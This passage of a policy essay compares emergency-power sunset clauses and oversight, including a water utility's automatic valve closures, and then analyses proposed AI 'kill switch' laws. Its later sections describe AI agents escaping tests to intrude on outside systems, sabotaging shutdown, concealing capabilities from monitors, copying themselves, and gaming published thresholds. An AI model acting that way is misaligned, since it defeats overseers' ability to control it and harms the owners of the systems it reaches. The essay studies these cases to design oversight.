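| Israel | Up to a year | A simple majority for up to a year at a time, without limit |

Under Ackerman's plan, 50 members of a 100-seat legislature could end the emergency at the first vote, but only 21 would be needed once the majority required to extend it reached 80%, after six or seven months. He expects the executive to use its powers more cautiously from the start because it will soon need votes from its opponents. The plan also lets legislators who have doubts vote for the emergency straight after an attack, when it would pass anyway, and against it later without looking weak.

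Ackerman would rather require a larger legislative majority for each extension of an emergency than set an absolute time limit. Poland's constitution sets such a limit. It allows an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60, after which the emergency ends even if the danger continues. He thinks a fixed limit invites officials to break the law.

His plan depends on enough legislators being willing to vote no. He concedes that Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened police and surveillance powers after the attacks, by overwhelming margins. But he cites a civil liberties scorecard on which 115 members of the House of Representatives voted the libertarian way at least 80% of the time. If a measure needed 80% of the vote, 88 of the 435 members could defeat it. The scorecard covers many issues, though, and doesn't show how those members would vote after a second attack. He also accepts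 that the check may be weak when the measures fall mainly on a small minority with few votes.

Requiring larger and larger majorities to extend an emergency also gives the executive a stronger reason to hide its mistakes, because it needs its opponents' support. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with full and immediate access to documents. The opposition would also control an inquest, which would publish a report within a year of the emergency's end.

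South Africa has adopted a milder version. Section 37 of its constitution, reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*, sets the limits in the table and requires a public debate before each extension. But during COVID-19 the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead of using section 37. That law let a minister extend the measures by a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and they lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. A strict time limit does little if officials can choose another power with a looser one, so the water council should also check what else the company could use to keep a district closed.

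### Canada's Emergencies Act in 2022

Canada's *Emergencies Act*, passed in 1988, has the most complete set of steps. The cabinet can declare an emergency at once but must give both houses of parliament its reasons within seven sitting days. Either house can end the emergency by voting against it. Ten senators or twenty members of the House of Commons can also force a debate on ending it, which must begin within three sitting days. The government must show parliament each new order within two sitting days, and a committee from both houses reports at least every 60 days. The government must start an inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end and give parliament the report within 360 days.

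The government used the Act for the first time on 14 February 2022. Protesters, many of them opposed to COVID-19 restrictions, had been blocking streets in central Ottawa with trucks, and others had blocked border crossings. The emergency measures banned some public assemblies and required banks to freeze certain protesters' assets. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration a week later by 185 votes to 151. The government revoked the declaration on 23 February, before the Senate had voted.

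The inquiry reported just within its deadline, after reviewing more than 85,000 documents and hearing 76 witnesses. Its head, Justice Paul Rouleau, concluded that the government had met the Act's "very high threshold" (Public Order Emergency Commission, 2023). But he did not find the facts overwhelming, and he accepted that reasonable and informed people could disagree with him (quoted in CPAC, *The Commission's Report*).

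In January 2024, a Federal Court judge ruled that there had been no national emergency to justify using Canada's Emergencies Act. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026. According to its summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that an emergency existed within the meaning of the Act, or that existing laws could not deal with the protests. The court also found that the measures had violated two constitutional rights by making it a crime to attend a protest, even peacefully, and by requiring banks to disclose customers' property without a warrant.

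On 22 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, as Bronskill reported in *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act in 2022* (2026). The government argues that the lower courts' reasoning would make the Act ineffective. Civil liberties groups also have appeals before the court.

Rouleau and the judges considered the same nine-day emergency, and both asked whether the cabinet had reasonable grounds. Their disagreement suggests that a threshold that seems clear in a statute can be hard to apply, even years later and with thousands of documents to consult. Inquiries and courts are not substitutes for each other. An inquiry can examine a wide range of issues and recommend reforms, as this one did with 56 recommendations. Only a court can declare a measure unlawful, and it can rule only on the questions brought to it. The first ruling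 came almost two years after the emergency and the final one is still to come, so legal review could not have protected anyone while the measures were in force.

The Act sets no deadline for carrying out the inquiry's recommendations. The government responded to them in Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations*, but publishing a response does not itself change the rules. The water council could require more, such as a vote on each recommendation within six months.

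### When renewal becomes routine

A sunset clause is useful only if the people who vote on renewal sometimes refuse. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since 1948. It lapses unless the Knesset, Israel's parliament, renews it at least once a year, and the Knesset has always done so. More may come to depend on an emergency the longer it lasts. Some Israeli laws, including one on the control of goods and services, apply only during a state of emergency, so ending it would mean replacing them first.

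In the United States, the president can renew a national emergency each year without a vote in Congress. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in force. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as President Trump did in 2019 after Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

Pennsylvania had a similar arrangement until 2021. The governor could declare a disaster emergency for 90 days and keep renewing it. When the legislature voted to end the COVID-19 emergency in 2020, the state's supreme court held that the governor could veto the resolution, and he did. In May 2021, voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment that limits a declaration to 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The legislature can now end a declaration early without the governor's agreement, and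 it ended the pandemic emergency the next month.

After the amendment, legislative inaction ended an emergency instead of letting it continue. The governor had renewed an emergency over opioid addiction every 90 days for more than three years, and it ended that August because the legislature did not extend it. Opioids were still killing thousands of Pennsylvanians a year, so the lapse could be seen as a useful check on a permanent emergency or as a failure to deal with a continuing one. A lapse alone doesn't show that anyone considered whether to extend the emergency. The council could address this problem by requiring a recorded vote before the permission for automatic closures expires.

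Some emergency powers may remain after the emergency ends. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government grew during wars and depressions and then shrank only partway back, a pattern he called the ratchet effect. One example is the withholding of income tax from wages, which Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War and never ended. Higgs thought that crises also change people's beliefs about what government should do, and that new agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts.

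That is at least a possible answer to Posner and Vermeule's complaint that nobody has shown a general mechanism. But his evidence comes from one country in a century when governments grew almost everywhere, so it is hard to say how much they would have grown without the crises.

Comparisons across countries give some support to strict limits. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) reports that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, among disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

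*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. Leaders who already want to weaken democracy may be quicker to declare emergencies, which would produce the same pattern. Countries with weak executives may also differ in other ways that save lives. Neither study proves that tighter emergency clauses protect people, but both are evidence against the assumption that giving the executive more power makes people safer.

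### When nobody declares the emergency

Under all these laws, the time limit starts when somebody declares an emergency. The water company's software closes a district's valves without a declaration, reopens them within four hours, and may do the same the next day. Six four-hour closures in a row would leave a district without water for a full day, although each one stayed within its limit. If the council relies only on the two-year limit on the permission itself, a district could go through hundreds of closures before anyone had to vote.

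The arrangement therefore needs one set of deadlines for each activation and another for the standing authorisation. The deadlines for an activation could run from when the valves close. Households would get notice within minutes, the closure would end after four hours unless the engineer extended it, and the company would publish its reasons within a week.

The closure rule also needs a limit on repeated use. One model is Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority each time emergency powers are renewed, but requiring more approvals before a third closure could leave the hospital unprotected if the contamination is real. It would be safer to let every closure begin and make later ones shorter. A second closure within 30 days might last two hours instead of four unless the engineer extends it, and a third might require a committee of councillors to meet the next day.

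The council may be unable to ratify each closure separately. The trigger in the earlier example activates in about 2.9% of periods. If each period is a day and the company has 20 districts, there would be roughly 214 closures a year, or about 18 for each monthly council meeting. The councillors would probably approve them in a single vote without reading the files, much as overloaded engineers approve code.

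They could instead receive a summary of every closure and investigate only some. Any closure that injured someone, exceeded the action envelope or led to a serious complaint would get a full inquiry. An auditor would also pick a few others at random for a full inquiry, because some mistakes do no visible harm the first time.

Like Ackerman's executive, the company is tempted to withhold embarrassing facts, and it holds nearly all the evidence. A log that the company can edit is therefore a poor basis for reviewing its conduct. The software could send the auditor a copy of each entry as it is made, and councillors who voted against the scheme should have the right to read these copies.

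When the second clock runs out after two years, the council should reconsider its original decision with better evidence than it had in March. By then, it should know how many closures were false, which neighbourhoods lost water most often and how well the engineer did in drills. If the vote fails or doesn't take place, the software should stop closing valves. The company would then respond much more slowly, so the council should schedule the vote months ahead and make sure the control room can still work by hand.

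The permission may also need to end early if the system changes. For example, the company might replace its fixed rule with an AI agent that chooses among several responses. The council would not have voted on that agent, even if the original permission had a year left.

### Paying for the harm

A lawful emergency action can still leave someone with losses that others should share. American courts have differed on whether that person must be compensated. During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the chief magistrate had a man's house blown up to stop the flames, and the owner sued because he could have saved more of his belongings. The California Supreme Court ruled against the owner in 1853 because necessity had justified the destruction. In 1910, the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that a shipowner had been prudent to keep his vessel tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm, but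 it made him pay for the damage to the dock.

The shipowner saved his own property at another person's expense, whereas the magistrate was trying to save a city, but the same fairness argument can apply to public action. If a closure protects 50,000 people and ruins one business, the 50,000 can cover the loss more easily than the owner can alone. Ackerman wants full compensation for innocent people detained in an emergency. In Canada, officials who act in good faith under the Emergencies Act are not personally liable, but the federal government can be, and people can claim reasonable compensation. South Africa's constitution goes further and forbids a law authorising an emergency from excusing the state for unlawful acts.

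Compensation can also improve the system. If the company pays each household $50 per closure, seven false closures a year in a district of 1,000 households would cost it $350,000, which might be enough to justify better sensors. The company should pay for closures caused by real alarms as well, because paying only for false ones would give it a reason to record doubtful alarms as real.

Payments like these work best for small, common losses. The owner of the burnt house needs a way to claim much more, and somebody outside the company should decide the claim. As with Robodebt, money cannot repair some harms, so a compensation scheme does not make it safe to automate an action that fails the earlier tests.

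### What makes people accept an automated decision

People's acceptance of both automated and human decisions depends heavily on whether they like the result. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) drew on many experiments and found that liking the result mattered much more than the procedure. A household without water will probably be unhappy however carefully the council voted.

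Procedure still makes some difference. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to each judge one of three arrangements: politicians deciding alone, AI deciding alone, or both deciding together. They measured input, throughput and output legitimacy separately.

| Kind of legitimacy | Politicians compared with politicians and AI together | AI alone |
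|---|---|---|
| Input | Politicians alone did better | People tended to see it as illegitimate |
| Throughput | No difference | People tended to see it as illegitimate |
| Output | No difference | People tended to see it as illegitimate |

The study found "no difference", but a sample of this size could miss a small effect. Participants also judged a description of how the EU might make policy, and were not living through an emergency such as the loss of their water supply.

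Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Public Services*, asked people in Britain to choose between different ways of using AI to process visas and parking permits. People tended to prefer more human involvement. But for parking permits, which required little discretion, they preferred less human involvement when the official had little freedom to decide. They were also more accepting of systems that were accurate, transparent and open to appeal. Human involvement did little to make up for poor accuracy.

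An appeal seems most valuable to people who get a bad result. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2023) described companies' decisions to American participants and varied how each company had made them. Decisions did not generally seem more legitimate when the company told people about the algorithm or assessed its impact beforehand. The chance to appeal made decisions with bad outcomes seem more legitimate, but not enough to make up for basing a decision on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as the day of the week or race.

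*How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), a British survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, supports the same conclusion. Of those surveyed, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and about two-thirds said the same of procedures for appealing its decisions.

These results give the water council a reason to offer appeals and keep a person involved, but they also show how the council could mislead the public. People may be reassured to hear that an engineer reviews each flush, even if she approves every one without looking. They may also accept an unfair rule because it benefits them. The council can therefore use surveys to find out whether people accept a measure, but not whether they have good reason to, as legitimacy requires.

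### Is consent given in advance enough?

One argument is that the council settled the matter in March, when it gave notice, heard objections and voted for a rule that was bound to produce some false alarms. Residents have benefited from the rule's protection ever since. On this view, a household that loses its water to a false alarm has no better complaint than someone who agrees to a lottery, loses and demands a new draw.

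The argument is fairly strong for results that people knew about when they agreed. If the company told the council to expect seven false closures a year in each district, the seventh is no reason to doubt the vote. Reopening the question after every bad night would also defeat the purpose of deciding in advance.

But nobody told the councillors about the hydrants. Medical law treats a similar problem as a defect in consent. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman with diabetes whose doctor knew of, but did not mention, a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son suffered severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must tell patients about the risks that would matter to them. Her agreement to the birth plan did not cover the undisclosed risk.

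By the same reasoning, how far the March vote justifies a result depends on what the councillors knew and could have found out.

| Result | Did the March vote cover it? |
|---|---|
| A false closure, at about the rate the company predicted | Yes |
| A dialysis clinic without water, after the company left it out of its report | No, because the company withheld a known risk |
| A fire crew without water, when nobody had asked about hydrants | Only formally, because the councillors could have found the risk and didn't |
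| A closure in response to a chemical reaction that no scientist had seen before | It covered the closure, but nobody could have weighed this result |

The vote gave the software permission to close the valves in all four cases, so a complaint that the company acted without authority would fail. People could still object that the rule was careless, or seek compensation for the harm it caused.

Some councillors voted against the rule and some residents moved to the district afterwards, so not everyone bound by it consented to it. Locke argued that people accept a government's authority by staying in its territory. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that this is like saying a man accepts a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, although he was carried aboard asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave. A resident who needs tap water is in a similar position.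 A majority can still bind people who disagree, but this is easier to justify when they can appeal, claim compensation and vote again soon.

Later ratification can supply part of what advance consent lacks, because the councillors now know what the rule does. But people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, so they may condemn a rule that was reasonable given what they knew before the fire, or praise a careless one because they were lucky.

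The council can reduce this problem by considering the March decision separately from Sunday's result. It should first ask whether the councillors did enough to find the risks, and then whether they would adopt the same rule today. If the only mistake was failing to ask about hydrants, it could keep the automatic closures and connect the software to the fire service's dispatch system. It should ask the same questions about a closure that stopped real contamination when there was no fire, because the hydrants would have been just as dry.

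## A worked case: emergency powers to halt AI systems

The water council could revise its rule because it had authority over the valves. Governments have much less authority over the most advanced AI systems. If one of these systems began breaking into hospital networks today, California could ask the developer to stop it or sue afterwards, but state officials could not order an immediate shutdown.

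Two proposals from 2026 would create that power, often called a "kill switch", but neither is law. One is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The other is part of a California state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the federal bill. The U.S. House record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so its wording may differ from the introduced version.

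Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the California report in September. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A state agency wrote the report with advice from four outside experts. Legislators can introduce bills based on it from 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly.

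| | H.R. 9917 | California's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who could give an order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | State officials |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Limit on the measure | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
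| If the developer objects | The order stands while the Secretary reconsiders it | The order stands unless a court suspends it |
| When the order ends | Not specified | Once the imminent danger has passed |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Review afterwards | A check on compliance and a report to Congress | An investigation by the state's emergency services office |

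### Whom the federal bill covers, and when

The bill applies to AI systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It covers a company only if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

These conditions depend more on sales than on danger. A company that spends $1 billion training a model and sells nothing would not be covered. A company whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $2 billion would not be covered until the following January. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward, considering abilities relevant to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. These updates could close the gaps without a new law.

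Any of four events would count as a covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

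The trigger for deaths and damage is clear but late, like the pandemic insurance that paid only after enough people had died. Ten people must already be dead, and investigators could need weeks to establish that the AI system caused at least $100 million in losses.

The loss-of-control trigger could activate much earlier, but it has no minimum level of harm. An AI agent might book a customer a more expensive flight than she asked for because it is collecting loyalty points. On a literal reading, the bill covers this incident because the agent pursued a goal nobody intended. The bill gives more serious examples, such as an agent that changes its own safety restrictions or gets unauthorised access to its own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it doesn't limit the trigger to cases like these.

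The announcement from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, the power applies only after an incident has occurred, but nobody has to show that a catastrophe was possible. A better trigger would combine early warning signs with a credible risk of serious harm.

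### Incidents that begin inside a test

All four triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exception makes sense for a test that stays contained, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a duty to report each instance might discourage them from looking for it.

It is hard to say whether the exception covers the Hugging Face intrusion, which came out of one of OpenAI's internal tests. The exception arguably applies because the intrusion began in a structured test. But the intrusion arguably stopped being a test when it reached a company that had not agreed to take part, and the bill's definition of red-teaming supports this view because it requires a "controlled environment". However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a developer could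 argue that a badly contained test still qualifies.

If the exception applies, the company doesn't have to report the incident and the Secretary cannot give an order about it. The sponsors may not have intended this, since their text is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. However, Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that they introduced the bill days after OpenAI admitted its part in the intrusion.

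The gap matters because developers often try out their newest systems in tests. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the July incident was a more capable model not yet released. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. This count comes from a politician's press release, but even a few such incidents would make the exception too wide.

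Congress could fix this by ending the exception as soon as a test affects a person who has not agreed to take part, or a system whose owner has not agreed. Developers could then keep contained failures private, but an escape would trigger the same duties as any other incident.

### What an order could do, and how long it could last

The Secretary could order a company to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down completely. The bill also directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare less drastic measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or switching services that depend on it to an earlier version. Anyone choosing among these options would have to consider whether the measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

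A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security then checks the confirmation with an audit, an inspection or remote data. These checks are a good safeguard against a system that only appears to have stopped.

The appeal procedure is weaker. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. Orders have no expiry date, so the Secretary can keep one in force by doing nothing. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. If a sunset clause made orders lapse after 14 days unless a court extended them, the government would have to show promptly that the danger remained.

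Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The $20 million maximum is about two weeks' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A company that takes in $50 billion makes that much in three and a half hours and might prefer to pay. For the largest companies, the power to seek a court order through the Attorney General would probably matter more.

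The bill does less to make sure an order would work. Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to require shutdown capability, but 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting systems down. The bill doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, or the three officials to name deputies or practise reaching one another outside working hours.

### What California's report adds

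California's report puts more weight on preparation. Developers would draw up containment plans with their cloud providers, and independent specialists would test the plans regularly, according to Al Bayan's Arabic-language news report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The tests would include checking whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The developer would have to contain a problem as soon as it found one, and the state would step in only if the danger was grave and the developer could not or would not act.

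Those specialists would also have to be independent of the companies they test. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the report suggests that the state could choose which auditor evaluates which company. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing a client if they reported that its shutdown control had failed.

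After each order, the state's emergency services office would investigate and update its guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The same office helped prepare the report. If it also advised officials to issue the order, it would be reviewing its own work, so a legislature that adopts the idea should give the inquiry to someone else.

The shorter reporting deadline would change less than it appears to. Under Senate Bill 53, a California law passed in 2025, developers already have to report an imminent threat within 24 hours (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The new 48-hour limit would replace the 15 days allowed for other critical incidents. But according to CalMatters, the law mainly requires developers to report deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already begun. An intrusion that hurts nobody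 might not have to be reported. California's report also recommends expanding the list of incidents, which probably matters more than shortening the deadline.

Neither deadline would have sped up OpenAI's July disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, because the company announced it a day after recognising its own agents' part in it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian government between 10 and 40 days after learning of the access. If a similar rule had applied there, a 48-hour limit would have brought that notice forward by 8 to 38 days, and a 15-day limit by at most 25 days and possibly not at all.

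Neither 48 hours nor 15 days is fast enough for the victims of an ongoing attack. The federal bill requires a company to tell its users about a shutdown order, but not to warn the owner of a system that its AI has broken into. The owner can often act sooner than any government, as Hugging Face did when it revoked its stolen credentials. A developer should therefore have to warn known victims at once, before it writes its report.

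### An incident that spreads in minutes

Suppose agents in a test get into 10 outside machines, and the number doubles every 20 minutes. The developer has an automatic control that cuts the test off from the network after five minutes. A duty manager can act after 40 minutes. She also phones government officials, who move quickly by government standards but still need another three hours and 20 minutes to check the facts, agree on a measure and deliver an order.

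| Time since the start | First effective response | Machines affected by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | The developer's automatic control | 12 |
| 40 minutes | The duty manager | 40 |
| 4 hours | A state order | About 41,000 |
| 48 hours | Action after a report at California's proposed deadline | As many as the agents can reach |
| 15 days | Action after a report at the federal deadline | As many as the agents can reach |

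The doubling would eventually stop because the agents would run out of vulnerable machines, but a state order still could not be the first line of defence. Even if officials cut their part from 200 minutes to 60, the agents would reach 320 machines, eight times as many as when the duty manager could act. The first containment has to be automatic, and the developer has to run it because only the developer can put it in place before the test begins.

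The order still has three uses. Officials can extend the containment to cloud providers and to other companies that run the same model. They can correct it, for instance by restoring service to a hospital that the developer cut off by mistake. They can also decide when the containment ends, because a developer losing money every hour has a reason to restart too soon. If the developer refuses to act, the order becomes the main response, and the table shows how much harm the refusal would already have caused.

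Some of the necessary guidance already exists in ten practices that three federal agencies published on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists among them a mechanism that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. Under the practices, developers should also assess the risks before they start or resume a test, and expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their controls. The practices apply to the situations that the federal bill's exception may leave out, but they are voluntary.

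An automatic control should have more freedom to interrupt a test than to shut down a widely used service. If it wrongly interrupts a test, the company may lose a day of research. If that loss counts as 1 unit of harm and a timely interruption avoids 99, the control should act whenever the chance of a real escape exceeds 1%. Wrongly shutting down a model that hospitals and banks use might do 300 units of harm. With the same 99 units at stake, the threshold rises to about 75%. Sensible limits would therefore let software disconnect any test and suspend individual accounts, but leave the shutdown of a widely used service to people.

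The automatic control also works only on the developer's side. In the example, the agents have already entered about 12 of other people's machines. Cutting off the test may stop the agents from using those machines, but the owners still have to find out what the agents changed or left behind.

### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

An automatic halt that resets easily is suitable only if the danger ends when the system stops. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds a framework on this point. The paper deals with catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. It divides the cases where people can still regain control into two kinds.

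*Accidental* loss of control comes from how systems interact. Trading agents at several banks might react to one another faster than anyone can supervise and drain a market of money. None of the agents is trying to escape, so separating them should stop the problem. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these cases.

In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against human control. It may adapt to its operators' actions and wait for them to relax. Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which people authorise increasingly strong measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Higher authorities would approve the more damaging measures.

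| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no significant restriction of infrastructure | Automatic shutdown switches and limits on how fast systems can act | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| Class 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and separation of national networks | Shutting networks and denying the system computing power |
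| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, despite catastrophic side effects |

Most of what the two proposals would authorise belongs in Class 0 or at the lower end of Class 1. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm could do enormous damage, but makes an exception for extreme cases in which people can no longer carry out a shutdown themselves.

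It also suggests that officials should use a class of measures once the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. That rule leaves out uncertainty. Let *D* be the harm that a measure would prevent if the alarm is real, and *C* the harm that the measure does whether the alarm is real or not. Acting costs *C*, and waiting costs *pD* on average, so acting is better when

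*p* > *C* / *D*

Shutting down a power grid might do $10 billion of damage. If the threat would also do $10 billion of damage, officials would have to be certain of it before a shutdown was worthwhile. If the threat would do $100 billion, a probability above 10% would be enough. A drastic measure therefore makes sense on uncertain evidence only when the damage it would prevent is several times greater than the damage it does.

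Gruetzemacher briefly describes earlier plans and builds on them. In two plans from RAND, an American research organisation, Somani and colleagues (2025) emphasise readiness within organisations and coordination among the many parties involved, while Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the institutions needed before an incident. Stix and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, offer a more specific playbook with its own classification of incidents. The federal bill would create a legal power but provides for little of this preparation.

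### Cases that are hard to classify

The framework requires responders to know which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the paper doesn't explain how to tell the kinds apart when an incident is first detected, and that some cases overlap. Many incidents would fit more than one kind at that stage.

| What people see | It might be accidental because | It might be adversarial because |
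|---|---|---|
| Agents in a security test attack an outside company | They are pursuing the test's objective too broadly | They are evading the limits on the test |
| A system keeps running after a stop command | The command never arrived | The system blocked it |
| Agents at several companies begin acting together | They are reacting to the same signals | They are coordinating against their operators |
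| An agent starts sending out private data | Someone introduced a software error | The agent, or a person who has hijacked it, is stealing the data |

Official definitions also differ on the last case. According to National Law Review, an agent that follows instructions an attacker hid in a document has not caused a "control incident" under the federal agencies' voluntary practices, because somebody instructed it. Under H.R. 9917, the same act might be a covered incident, because neither the developer nor the operator intended it. A company could classify the event correctly under one document and wrongly under the other while the data was still leaking.

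Responders can cut the system off from the network before they settle the motive, because this first step helps in all four cases and people can reverse it if they were wrong. The classification matters much more when someone wants to turn the system back on. A circuit breaker that resets itself after 15 minutes would suit agents that had reacted to the same signal, but it would give a hostile system another chance to do harm.

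Suppose the system has been quiet since the cutoff, and there is a 10% chance that it was adversarial. Restarting a hostile system would do 50 units of harm, so the expected harm of restarting is 5 units. Keeping it off for another day does 2 units of harm, so waiting is better, as it would be at any probability above 4%. An uncertain incident should therefore trigger an automatic halt, as an accident would, but a person should have to approve the restart after an investigation, as in an adversarial incident.

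California's principle that an order should end once the danger has passed must be applied carefully for the same reason. A system that has stopped misbehaving may be safe, or it may be contained but unchanged. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger, and suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them. A statute could require evidence that the developer has found and removed the cause, and set a deadline for producing it so that the order doesn't continue indefinitely.

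The argument for publishing triggers in full is also weaker when an AI system is hostile, because the system can use the published threshold to stay just below it. The legislature could publish the conditions for an order and what the order can do, while independent auditors inspect the monitoring software's exact settings in private.

### Vague triggers and abuse

The power to shut down AI systems also gives its holder power over the companies that own them. Under H.R. 9917, a Secretary who wanted a favour from a developer could threaten to issue an order over a minor unintended behaviour. The order would take effect at once, and the official who gave it would decide the first appeal. The Secretary must consult two colleagues, but this is a limited check because the Secretary does not need their agreement and all three serve the same president.

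Courts offer some protection because a judge can restrain a security measure against an AI company before deciding the whole case. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026), though that case involved a different power from a shutdown order. Court review of a shutdown order would be more useful if the law set a deadline and made the government publish its reasons. H.R. 9917 exempts the non-public information that companies submit from disclosure. It requires a report to Congress after each order but sets no date for it.

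California's trigger is harder to abuse because it requires compelling evidence and an imminent catastrophic threat. The trigger's reference to a "serious risk" of losing human control is vaguer. State law already defines catastrophic risk for other purposes, using thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A statute could borrow that definition and let officials act when such harm is highly probable.

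### The harm of a wrongful shutdown

Many users of a model have nothing to do with the incident that leads to its shutdown. Suppose 2 million businesses and people each lose $20 a day without it, or $40 million a day in total. If the company asks for reconsideration at the end of the 48 hours and the Secretary takes the full five days, users lose $280 million, nearly three times the damage that triggers the power, before the company gets its first answer.

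The graduated measures are the best reply to this objection. If one group of accounts is causing the trouble, officials can suspend those accounts and leave everyone else connected. Switching to an earlier version could keep essential services running if someone has tested that version and it doesn't share the fault. Companies that depend on AI for urgent work also need a way to continue without it, whether or not the law allows a halt, because a technical failure could cut them off just as suddenly.

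The federal bill does not compensate users for wrongful orders. Compensation would give officials a reason to choose narrow measures, but it could also make them too cautious, so the money should come from a common fund rather than the budget of the agency that gives the order.

### Copies beyond reach

An order to a developer works best on a model that runs only on computers the developer owns or rents. If people have downloaded the model, or someone has stolen it, the developer can't switch off their copies. According to Al Bayan, California's report says that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The federal bill would let the Secretary give orders only to covered companies, which might not include a small cloud provider with a stolen copy.

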